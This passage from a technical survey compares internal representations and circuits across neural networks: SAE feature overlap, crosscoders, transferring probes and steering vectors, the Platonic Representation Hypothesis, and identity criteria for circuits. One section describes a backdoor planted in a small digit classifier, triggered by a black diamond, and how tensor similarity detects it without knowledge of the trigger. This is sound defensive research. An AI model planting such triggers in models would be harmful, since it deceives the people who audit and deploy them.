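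Grant found fairly high CKA between the hidden states of the recurrent networks and those of two-layer transformers, but swaps between them mostly failed. According to Grant, the recurrent network carries a running count forward, while the transformer recomputes the count from earlier tokens at every step. Changing one hidden state therefore changes what the recurrent network does next but has little effect on the transformer. CKA did not detect this difference in how the two use their activations. But the failed swaps don't show that the two encode numbers differently, because the transformer can bypass a swap at one position by attending to others.

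A better test of encoding compares networks of the same design. Grant trained recurrent networks to output the number of objects, that number modulo 4, or that number rounded to a multiple of three. Distributed alignment search found a single number variable in each network, but exchanging it between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than exchanging it within one network. A rotation therefore doesn't fully align the number variables across tasks.

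Even a successful exchange may not identify the variable correctly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search, found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, but that subspace split into parts that represented the identities of the words. Exchanging an "entailment" subspace between two models could therefore succeed because both store the words there.

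### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

SAEs divide a subspace into features that depend partly on the SAE's own training, which complicates matching two models feature by feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the extraction seed.

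"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared between two SAEs. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features.

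Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that use ReLU and an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active features were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Many unmatched features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its best match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

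Two SAEs can span the same subspace with different features. Suppose a model represents dollar signs by a unit vector $a$ and euro signs by a unit vector $b$, at 60 degrees to each other. One dictionary contains $a$ and $b$. Another contains $a$ and $b - a$, and represents a euro sign as the sum of the two. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the cosine between $b$ and $b - a$ is 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule only one of the two features is shared. With a sparsity penalty, the first dictionary would have the lower loss. However, Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between large SAEs to a loss with many local optima.

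These results limit what feature matching can show about two models. If two SAEs trained on the same Pythia activations share 42% of their features, a similar overlap between SAEs from two different models would be no evidence that the models differ. High overlap can also mislead. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from one extraction seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped other researchers match features between adjacent layers.

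Researchers who write of a "universal feature space" usually mean that features that lie close together in one model have counterparts that lie close together in another. This is a weaker claim than a one-to-one match. It could be true even if many individual features had no exact partner, so it would not guarantee that a particular feature transfers. The measured similarity also depends on how researchers choose the pairs, since discarding poor matches first will make the spaces look more alike.

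Crosscoders avoid matching altogether by learning one dictionary for both models, with a separate decoder direction for each. If a feature's direction has almost zero length in one model, the feature appears to be specific to the other. Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty in standard crosscoders can produce such features artificially.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in a chat model and 0.15 in its base model. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths that the crosscoder reconstructs in the two models. With a penalty of 0.4, it minimises

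$$(1-a)^2 + (0.15-b)^2 + 0.4(a+b), \qquad a, b \geq 0$$

The solution is $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$. The concept looks specific to the chat model, although the base model represents it weakly.

The total penalty is also the same for one shared feature, $0.4(a+b)$, as for two model-specific features, $0.4a$ and $0.4b$, so a crosscoder can split a shared concept in two. Minder and colleagues found that BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their strength, substantially reduced these problems. Under that limit, a split concept takes up two active features instead of one. Even a correctly identified shared feature shows only that the concept is active in both models, so researchers still need interventions to find out whether both use it.

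### Moving probes and steering vectors through learned maps

Probes and steering vectors are both directions, but a linear map changes them in different ways. Suppose $h_B = M h_A$. A steering vector $\delta$ is a change in the activations, so it becomes $M\delta$. A probe $w$ must give the same score as before, so it becomes $M^{-\top} w$. These formulas agree for a rotation, but may not for other maps. If $M$ multiplies one coordinate by 0.2 and the other by 5, the direction $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.2, 5)$ as a steering vector and $(5, 0.2)$ as a probe, and these two results are almost perpendicular.

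Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probing and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used linear maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. A linear map between models of different widths has no exact inverse, so they fitted a separate map each way. They compared steering vectors at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount.

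| | Transferred probe | Transferred steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to do | Tell texts with the property from texts without it | Change the model's output |
| Share of the receiving model's own result | 81% to 91% of the AUC above chance | 44% to 93% of the steering effect |

The probes kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the receiving models' own probes had AUCs close to 1, where a large loss of separation lowers the AUC only slightly. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and were ahead in nine comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under rules that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, so some of the loss in steering may come from poor maps.

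The direction that detects a property best is often poor for steering, even within one model. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe directions had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations. So when a probe transfers to another model, that is evidence that the model contains the same information, but weak evidence that it uses the information in the same way.

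Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared directions by their effect on the output. For each word $t$, they calculated

$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score the word at the output, and $J$ is the average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to an earlier layer. To a first approximation, adding $v_t$ at the earlier layer raises the word's score more than any other vector of the same length.

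Researchers tested 17 models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors for 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words. They then measured how each transferred vector changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words, and compared these changes with those caused by the receiving model's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, about 92% of the 0.85 and 0.78 achieved by the best linear map.

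This is good evidence that a rotation captures most of the linear correspondence between current open-weight models. However, a linear map fitted only to the output vectors $u_t$, with no information about intermediate layers, reached 0.68, so much of the agreement may come from the models' output vocabularies, especially in late layers. The test also covers only single words, which may transfer more easily than a trait such as honesty.

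Earlier studies had mixed results. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also fitted a map on output vectors and used it to transfer steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. In most cases, their effects followed similar trends to those of the original vectors. Chen and colleagues, who transferred SAEs between model sizes, found that vectors for changing a response's language worked for only some languages and tended to work better for more common ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

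*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that a rotation transferred directions from Gemma's SAEs to Llama better than linear regression did, though the transferred directions worked less well than Llama's own steering vectors. A rotation may do better when data is limited, because an unrestricted map has far more freedom to fit noise.

Transfer can also fail because of how researchers apply the map. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transforms a steering vector $v$ into $Av + p$, where $p$ is the constant in an affine map between activations. But a steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel. Including it adds the same vector to every transferred direction, whatever concept it represents.

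### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that such similarities are part of a general trend in which neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because they treat images and text as partial views of the same underlying events, like the shadows in Plato's cave. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested the idea by measuring whether models place the same items close together.

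How precise the hypothesis is depends on which maps between representations it allows. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states it as convergence "up to some transform" and notes that researchers variously allow shifts, changes of scale and rotations. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, while an arbitrary invertible map may preserve neither.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the reported trend came from the size of the models. Width raises the chance level of scores such as CKA. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, and deeper models offer more chances for a high one. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which image went with which caption and recalculated the highest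 score. They then rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A local measure, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Unrelated models would share only about 1% of neighbours, so this measure has much less chance agreement to remove. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

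Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. This is weaker than the Platonic version, since matching all distances would also match the neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is compatible with some global convergence, but it removes much of the evidence for a strong trend.

Murphy and Brostow asked a different question and found stronger global agreement. They compared the word vectors $v_t$ of 23 language models using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. At the same relative depth in late layers, models from different families scored 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The output vectors alone scored 0.64. Agreement rose with model size up to about one billion parameters, then levelled off. Language models can therefore share a lot of global structure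 even if vision and language models do not become more alike as they grow.

The results across vision and language were more limited. Transferring word vectors into image classifiers trained without text had some effect in the right direction for every pair of models. But the average effect was only 23% of that of the classifier's own vectors, and two thirds of it was shared with related classes. Vision models trained without labels or text showed no such agreement.

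Another objection is philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but argues that Huh and colleagues never identify a suitable target for them to converge to. In their account, the underlying reality is a probability distribution over events, which is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an activation is high for dogs and for foxes seen at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Even if two models' activations matched on every image, that wouldn't show which interpretation is correct. The paper suggests studying how models use their representations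 in tasks.

### Why shared representations can support different computations

Even perfect convergence would not show that models compute in the same way. Suppose two models have a layer with the same three activations, $u$, $v$ and $uv$, on the English and French questions. One model answers by reading $v$. The other ignores $v$ and multiplies $u$ by $uv$, which gives the same result. The models answer every question alike, and their representations are identical, so CCA and CKA are both 1. But if we replace $v$ with its value from a question with the opposite answer, only the first model changes its answer.

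Models trained on similar data are likely to store similar information, because predicting well requires distinguishing many of the same cases. This requirement restricts what information their layers contain much more than how later layers use it. The clock and pizza networks for modular addition may be an example. They appear to share a first-layer representation, but their outputs depend differently on the inputs.

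Murphy and Brostow partly answer this objection, because the vectors in their experiments describe how activations affect the output. They conclude that models also converge in how they act on their representations. But $J$ combines the effects of all the later layers into one matrix, so models with quite different intermediate steps can have the same $J$. $J$ is also an average. In the model that multiplies $u$ by $uv$, a change in $uv$ has opposite effects in English and French, so its average effect is zero although the answer depends on it. The measure would show that this model differs from the one that reads $v$, but not how the model gets its answer.

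Networks with different representations can also run the same computation. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that both CKA and a variant of CCA grouped networks by architecture when they had learned the same task. We can't determine from these scores alone whether the architectures use different algorithms or run one algorithm in different coordinates. The two hand-built networks for comparing pairs of objects show that the second is possible. They run the same algorithm, but neither network's activations can be calculated from the other's.

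## Matching circuits by position, wiring, weights and timing

Researchers can compare how two circuits are built, rather than what they do or what their activations represent. This structural criterion has several variants, and two circuits can match under one but not another.

| What has to match | What the rule ignores | What counts as a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | A component's function and its index within the layer | A head halfway through one model has its counterpart near the end of the other |
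| Connections | Indices, depth and the directions of activations | A connection is missing, extra or leads somewhere else |
| Weights after alignment | Symmetries, such as the order of heads | The weights still differ under the best alignment |
| Time of appearance in training | Function, place and connections | One component forms after many more training tokens than the other |

None of these rules tests what a circuit computes, so researchers usually look for components with the same function first, then check whether their structure also matches.

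### Trott's five axes

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding might carry over to another model:

- functional: components in both models do the same job;
- developmental: they emerge at similar points in training;
- positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth;
- relational: they interact with other components in the same way;
- configurational: they occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space.

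The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by gene expression, function, timing and anatomical connections, even though nervous systems vary widely in detail. Trott considers induction heads promising because they appear to match across models on every axis except the configurational one. But the relational match adds little evidence, because an induction circuit by definition contains a previous-token head and an induction head.

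Trott largely accepts the objection that function alone is enough to establish that two circuits are the same, calling function the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other axes further describe how circuits are similar or different. If two circuits do the same job but emerge at different times, that is worth knowing, especially if the delay is related to another difference between the models. Agreement on several axes also makes it more plausible that the circuits are the same.

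Under this reply, similar structure is evidence that two mechanisms are the same, but it isn't required. That seems right for a general claim, such as that both models can look back one token. But position also matters if a researcher wants to reuse an intervention on a particular layer.

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. They are simple and useful enough that even small models should have them. The study covered nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 checkpoints per model. The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

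$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to the previous token. If a head gives the previous token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens would score 0.36 on four tokens and 0.14 on 20.

Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each model. In all four sizes, its score began to rise sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth function of training step alone explained 95% of the variance across all the models. Over training, the average correlation between scores was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score tended to start rising earlier, rise more steeply and reach a higher peak.

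The timings do agree, but only roughly. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will have a high correlation. Trott also had no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and at most one between 1,000 and 50,000, so the onset could vary by hundreds of steps without showing up. The higher peaks in larger models could partly reflect the number of heads, since the best of 384 heads in Pythia-410M is likely to score higher than the best of 24 in Pythia-14M.

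The heads were much less consistent in position. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their position is not. The positional result is less robust, because an alternative score, which divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, gave the same result for timing but not for position.

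Both results concern only attention patterns. Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions, so the study does not show whether the heads have the same function.

Timing is also a poor way to tell mechanisms apart. Induction heads form in Pythia soon after 2 billion tokens, so a rule based on timing alone could match a previous-token head in one model with an induction head in another. Similar timing doesn't imply that models later use these heads the same way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models with about a billion parameters. Their induction and previous-token heads all formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training tokens, but the circuits for more complex tasks differed between architectures in the finished models.

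### One ability in two different layers

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's representations of the same word in two sentences and checked how well this distance predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. In Pythia-14M, the distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings, compared with about 60% in the best Pythia model.

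Two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M attended strongly from an ambiguous noun to the word that clarifies its meaning. To test whether the model relied on these heads, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero. This reduced performance more than zeroing the same matrices in two other heads in the layer.

Rivière and Trott then repeated the performance and attention measurements on nine other seeds, using all 154 checkpoints. Performance rose sharply at similar points in every seed, and the heads' attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They suggest that different mechanisms may support the same ability, even in models with the same architecture and data.

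The evidence for different mechanisms is fairly weak. The heads in the other seeds were identified by attention alone, and a small difference in attention can decide which layer contains the strongest head. A mechanism could also do the same thing one layer later. Whether that counts as a mismatch depends on how much variation in depth we allow. In a six-layer model, layers 3 and 4 are at relative depths of 0.50 and 0.67. A tolerance of 0.17 would match them, but in a 24-layer model it would allow a shift of about four layers.

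This result may also not be independent of Trott's finding about previous-token heads, which came from the same nine seeds and involved the same two layers. In the original sentences, the disambiguating word always came immediately before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would attend to it. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two layer-3 heads attended mainly to "of". The other still attended to "friendly", so at least one head did more than attend to the previous token.

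### Comparing wiring as a graph

To compare connections, we can draw each circuit as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow for each connection. Two graphs match if we can pair their nodes so that every arrow in one has a counterpart in the other.

Suppose two models solve IOI with these small circuits. D is a duplicate-token head, S an S-inhibition head and N a name mover.

| Circuit | Connections |
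|---|---|
| A | D → S, S → N, N → output |
| B | D → S1, D → S2, S1 → N, S2 → N, N → output |

Circuit A has four nodes, including the output, and circuit B has five, so their nodes can't match one to one. The best pairing matches three of B's five connections, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.6.

We can make the two graphs match by splitting S into two heads that read the same input and each write part of S's output. If S writes a signal of strength 4, the new heads could write signals of strength 3 and 1. The residual stream adds these, so N receives the same signal as before, and A's graph is now identical to B's.

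The difference still matters for some findings. Removing S from the original circuit A removes the whole signal, but removing S1 from B might remove only three quarters of it. A finding about the group of S-inhibition heads could therefore transfer even if a finding about one head does not. This kind of difference could be why He and colleagues found circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small and its retrained counterparts.

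We need to limit which nodes can be split or merged, or we could reduce every circuit to a single node and make them all match. A reasonable rule is to merge two heads only if they have the same neighbours and interchange interventions show that they carry the same information. Having the same neighbours is not enough, because S1 could carry the position of the repeated name and S2 the name itself. Merging them would then hide how this circuit differs from one that carries only the position.

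Graphs also vary between repeated extractions from the same model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, reports that circuits of whole components extracted with different seeds had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the model and task. This variation is the baseline for comparing circuits from two models.

The baseline should also include random graphs of the same size, because searching for the best pairing raises the score. Without labels for what the nodes do, even a perfect match can mean little. Circuit A, for example, is a chain of three connections, which we could find in almost any network.

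### Redundancy and backup heads

Backup heads are the hardest case for comparing wiring, because their connections matter only when other heads fail. In GPT-2 small, they take over when researchers ablate the name mover heads, so the wiring we map depends on whether we map it before or after the ablation.

Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference in each of two models. Only the first model has a backup head, which normally adds nothing but adds 2.8 when the name mover is ablated. In normal operation, the two circuits have the same active connections and output. But ablating the name mover lowers the logit difference by 0.2 in the first model and by 3 in the second. A researcher who relied on this ablation might wrongly conclude that the first model barely uses its name mover.

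These two models share a mechanism if the claim is only about how they normally find the name, but not if it also covers what happens after damage. Someone who wants to switch off the behaviour needs to compare what happens after damage too. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can measure both what a head contributes directly to the output and what changes when they remove it. They can also ablate heads in groups.

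Redundancy may increase with model size, which would make single-head ablations hard to compare. Rivière and Trott found that ablating their target heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M. They suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function. However, they also targeted a much smaller share of the larger model's heads (six of 384, compared with two of 24).

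The most important head can also change during training. In Pythia-14M, ablating one of the two layer-3 heads did more damage early on, and ablating the other did more later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". Two models at different stages of this change could have circuits that look different even though both go through the same sequence.

### Comparing weights through tensor similarity

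Comparing weights usually requires searching for the best alignment, and that search can fail. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid the search by studying networks whose function they can calculate exactly from the weights. They want a score that is efficient to compute, doesn't depend on a dataset, and isn't changed by symmetries or by spreading a mechanism from one neuron or layer across several.

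Their networks use bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of numbers instead of applying a function such as GELU:

$$f(x) = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big)$$

Here $L$, $R$ and $D$ are weight matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $x$ includes a constant 1. Each output is a weighted sum of products $x_j x_k$, with the weights

$$A_{ijk} = \sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk}$$

This three-dimensional table is a tensor. Since $x_jx_k = x_kx_j$, only the average of $A_{ijk}$ and $A_{ikj}$ affects the output, so the method replaces both entries with their average. Tensor similarity is then the cosine between two models' tensors:

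$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues weight the entries so that $\langle A,B\rangle$ equals the average product of the two models' outputs when the inputs are Gaussian noise. For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ with a single neuron, and another uses two neurons to compute

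$$\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The two expressions are equal, so the tensors are the same after averaging and the score is 1. The method handles the difference in neuron count without matching or splitting nodes.

It doesn't fully achieve this for deeper networks. Averaging over every ordering of the inputs would take too much computation, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average within each layer separately. This can give a low score to networks that compute the same function. Suppose two networks both output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. The first starts by computing $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, and the second starts with $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$. The layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0, because the networks have no first-layer product in common.

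That could be an advantage if we want different intermediate steps to count as different mechanisms. But the score is also 0 if one network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ in its first layer, while the other carries them forward and multiplies them in its second. The score was supposed to ignore differences in the depth at which two networks perform the same step.

The experiments mostly compared checkpoints from a single training run. In the first, a one-layer network learned to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. The researchers started with 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later restored it. When they compared only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, the checkpoints trained with and without 9 formed clearly separate groups.

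In the second experiment, they trained the same kind of network to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. This backdoor worked on 96% of images with the diamond, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how much more similar checkpoints were within the periods before and after the backdoor than across them:

| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
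| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, without correcting for symmetries | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor entries for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest separation, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to make that comparison. Tensor similarity can reveal the change without knowledge of the trigger because the score covers inputs that never appear in ordinary data. The disadvantage is that the score can also be low for two models that always agree in practice. If one model computes $x_1x_2$ and another computes $x_1x_2 + 3x_3x_4$, their similarity is only 0.32, even if $x_3x_4$ is 0 for every realistic input.

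The other two experiments tracked how models change during training. In a network trained on addition modulo 113, tensor similarity separated the initial, memorising and final stages, and showed that the network kept reorganising after it began to answer unseen examples correctly. In a two-layer attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters, tensor similarity distinguished several stages, while most other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

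A test in the appendix did compare different seeds. The researchers compared the change in one model's tensor as it learned the digit 9 with the checkpoints of a model trained from another seed. The similarity fell when the second model forgot the digit and rose when it relearned it, so some of what the two models learned about 9 was similar. But both models had to connect the same pixels to the same label, which makes their tensors easier to match than intermediate steps.

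For modular addition, two networks that use different frequencies would score as different, even when renaming the numbers would turn one into the other.

Tensor similarity also doesn't work on GPT-2, Pythia or most other current models, because their nonlinear functions prevent this exact calculation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that bilinear models can perform comparably to standard ones and would be useful for testing ideas even if they performed worse.

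### Universal Circuits in vision models

Universal Circuits, another 2026 method, compares ordinary vision models by learning one set of features for both. It builds on the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A transcoder uses activations from one layer to predict those of the next, as a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread explains. According to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), a CLT encodes the input to each MLP as a sparse set of features $z_i$ and uses them to predict MLP outputs:

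$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i\leq j} z_i W_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$$

The output at layer $j$ is a sum of contributions from features at that layer and earlier layers. The term for layer $i$ measures how much that layer contributes to layer $j$, so researchers can trace a circuit across layers.

The shared features in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) represented concepts in several models, but the method did not trace circuits. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) across layers and models in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*. They trained Universal Circuits on pairs of large vision models, with one objective that encourages sparsity and another that preserves the models' outputs. For each class of image, such as "rabbit", they then pruned each model's circuit and looked for features that remained in both.

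The shared part typically contained a few hundred features per pair of models. On its own, it achieved 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but remained in only one model's circuit. The researchers attribute this to the models weighting shared concepts differently. They also transferred a class from one model to another without any gradient steps in the second model. They conclude that large vision models use shared algorithms that span several layers.

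The transfer is stronger evidence than the overlap because it tests whether the second model can use the shared features. But the second model might be able to use them even if it would have learned the class differently. The accuracy figures are relative to the full circuits, not the original models, so a figure of 90% would mean 72% accuracy if the full circuit were 80% accurate.

Replacing a model's real computations with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can introduce errors. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replacing the MLPs in late layers of a vision model had little effect on accuracy, but replacing them in every layer and at every image position reduced it.

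A CLT may also leave out intermediate steps. Suppose a model detects ears in layer 1, uses them to detect a rabbit's head in layer 2, and then recognises the rabbit in layer 3. A CLT could connect the ear feature directly to layer 3, and a sparsity objective encourages this because omitting the head uses fewer features. A second model that goes straight from ears to rabbit would then appear to have the same circuit. To rule this out, researchers would need to intervene on the original models' intermediate activations as well as on the CLT features.

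## Testing a claim that two models share a capability

A claim that two models share a capability may mean only that both can do a task, which we can test by comparing their outputs. It may also mean that both use the same mechanism to do it, which is harder to show. The evidence we need for that depends on how we plan to use the result.

| Purpose | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Choosing either model for a familiar task | Outputs |
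| Reusing a monitor | The subspace that the monitor reads |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | The algorithm |
| Reusing an edit to the weights | The structure |

A monitor, such as a probe that flags unsafe requests, reads particular directions in a model's activations. It can work in a second model if a known map matches those directions to the second model's, even if that model uses the information differently. McCann's SAEs, for example, failed on other seeds until a rotation aligned the activations.

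Matching directions aren't enough to predict whether two models will behave alike on new inputs. Suppose two models check lists for duplicates, one by sorting and the other by counting. They may store the same numbers in the same directions and agree on every list of ten items, but fail on different lists of a hundred.

An edit to the weights changes particular matrices, so to repeat it in a second model we need to find a component there that does the same job. Two models could run the same algorithm and still respond differently to the edit if only one has backup heads.

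### What a criterion has to state

An identity criterion needs five parts before anyone can test it:

- the level of description, such as outputs, an algorithm, a subspace or individual components;
- the permitted maps, such as reordering heads or rotating the residual stream;
- the tolerance, or how large a mismatch still counts as a match;
- the chance baseline, or the score that unrelated models would get;
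- a known non-match that the criterion rejects.

Labels such as "name mover" need definitions too. Mechanistic Validity, a project that sets standards for interpretability claims, calls for a measurable rule for when a head qualifies for its label. It also calls for researchers to set the metric, threshold and dataset before they collect evidence. Otherwise, they can explain away a low score by saying the circuit is more distributed than they thought.

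A single random draw can give a misleading baseline. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated random heads in Pythia 1B, matching the number in each layer to the circuit under study. The first draw raised the model's result on an induction test from 4% to 36%, but eight more draws averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. In OLMo 1B, all nine draws gave results between 0.75% and 1.95%, so a single draw would have been enough.

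Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, used a criterion that rejected too much. They treated a model's layers as steps in time and fitted a matrix describing how each step changes a set of functions of the residual stream. The matrix's eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates used, so they can be compared without aligning the models. They counted two models as different if their eigenvalues were further apart than two estimates from separate halves of one model's data.

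By this rule, all 36 comparisons between model families came out as different, but so did all nine comparisons between Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds. Even the closest seed pair had a distance 4.64 times the limit. Dhor and Chen explain that the limit covered only sampling noise, not the error from fitting a separate set of functions to each model, which more data cannot remove. The distances were still informative, since a seed pair was closer than a cross-family pair about 75% of the time. Dhor and Chen recommend using different seeds of the models being compared to set the limit.

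Two seeds of the same model can serve as a known match only if different seeds should count as the same, which is often the question. An exact copy with its heads reordered and its residual stream rotated is a safer known match. For a known non-match, researchers can use an untrained model of the same architecture. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found the IOI algorithm in untrained models, so those maps would fail this check.

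A test that cannot fail is also uninformative. McCann set pass marks in advance for outputs, weights, and the effects of patching and ablating components. Within a single model, the predicted effects matched the measured ones with correlations above 0.9995. But the predictions came from integrated gradients, which must match the measured effects up to a small numerical error. McCann therefore treats these passes as checks on the software, and only the comparisons between seeds, which failed, as real tests.

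### Why a similarity threshold is not an identity relation

If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Similarity scores don't work this way. Suppose A, B and C are unit vectors for a feature in three aligned models. If A and B have a cosine of 0.9, the angle between them is 25.8 degrees. If C lies another 25.8 degrees away in the same direction, then

$$\cos(A, C) = 2(0.9)^2 - 1 = 0.62$$

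A threshold of 0.7 would match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Two vectors that each barely pass this threshold with a third can have a cosine of −0.02 with each other, making them almost perpendicular.

When researchers follow a feature through a series of checkpoints or models, small changes can add up even if every step passes the similarity test. After four steps with a cosine of 0.9 between consecutive vectors, the last vector could have a cosine of −0.23 with the first.

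If two models each match a third up to an exact symmetry such as rotation, they also match each other, because rotations can be reversed and combined. Approximate matches don't guarantee this, so researchers can either compare every pair directly or compare each model with one reference using a stricter threshold. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.7 between any two models, each needs a cosine of at least $\sqrt{(1+0.7)/2}$, or about 0.92, with the reference. A distance like the one Sun and Toneva use between interpretations limits how much the differences can add up. If A is within $\varepsilon$ of B and B is within $\varepsilon$ of C, then A is within $2\varepsilon$ of C.

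### Is identity a convention?

In the ICML paper *Position*, Glukhov (2026) argues that model identity is a convention, not a property of the model. He considers three bases for it. Matching behaviour can't establish identity, because two models that agree on every test may differ on an untested input. Internal structure can't either, because symmetries allow many sets of weights to compute the same function. If identity depends on the training process, we still need a rule for when two runs produce the "same" system.

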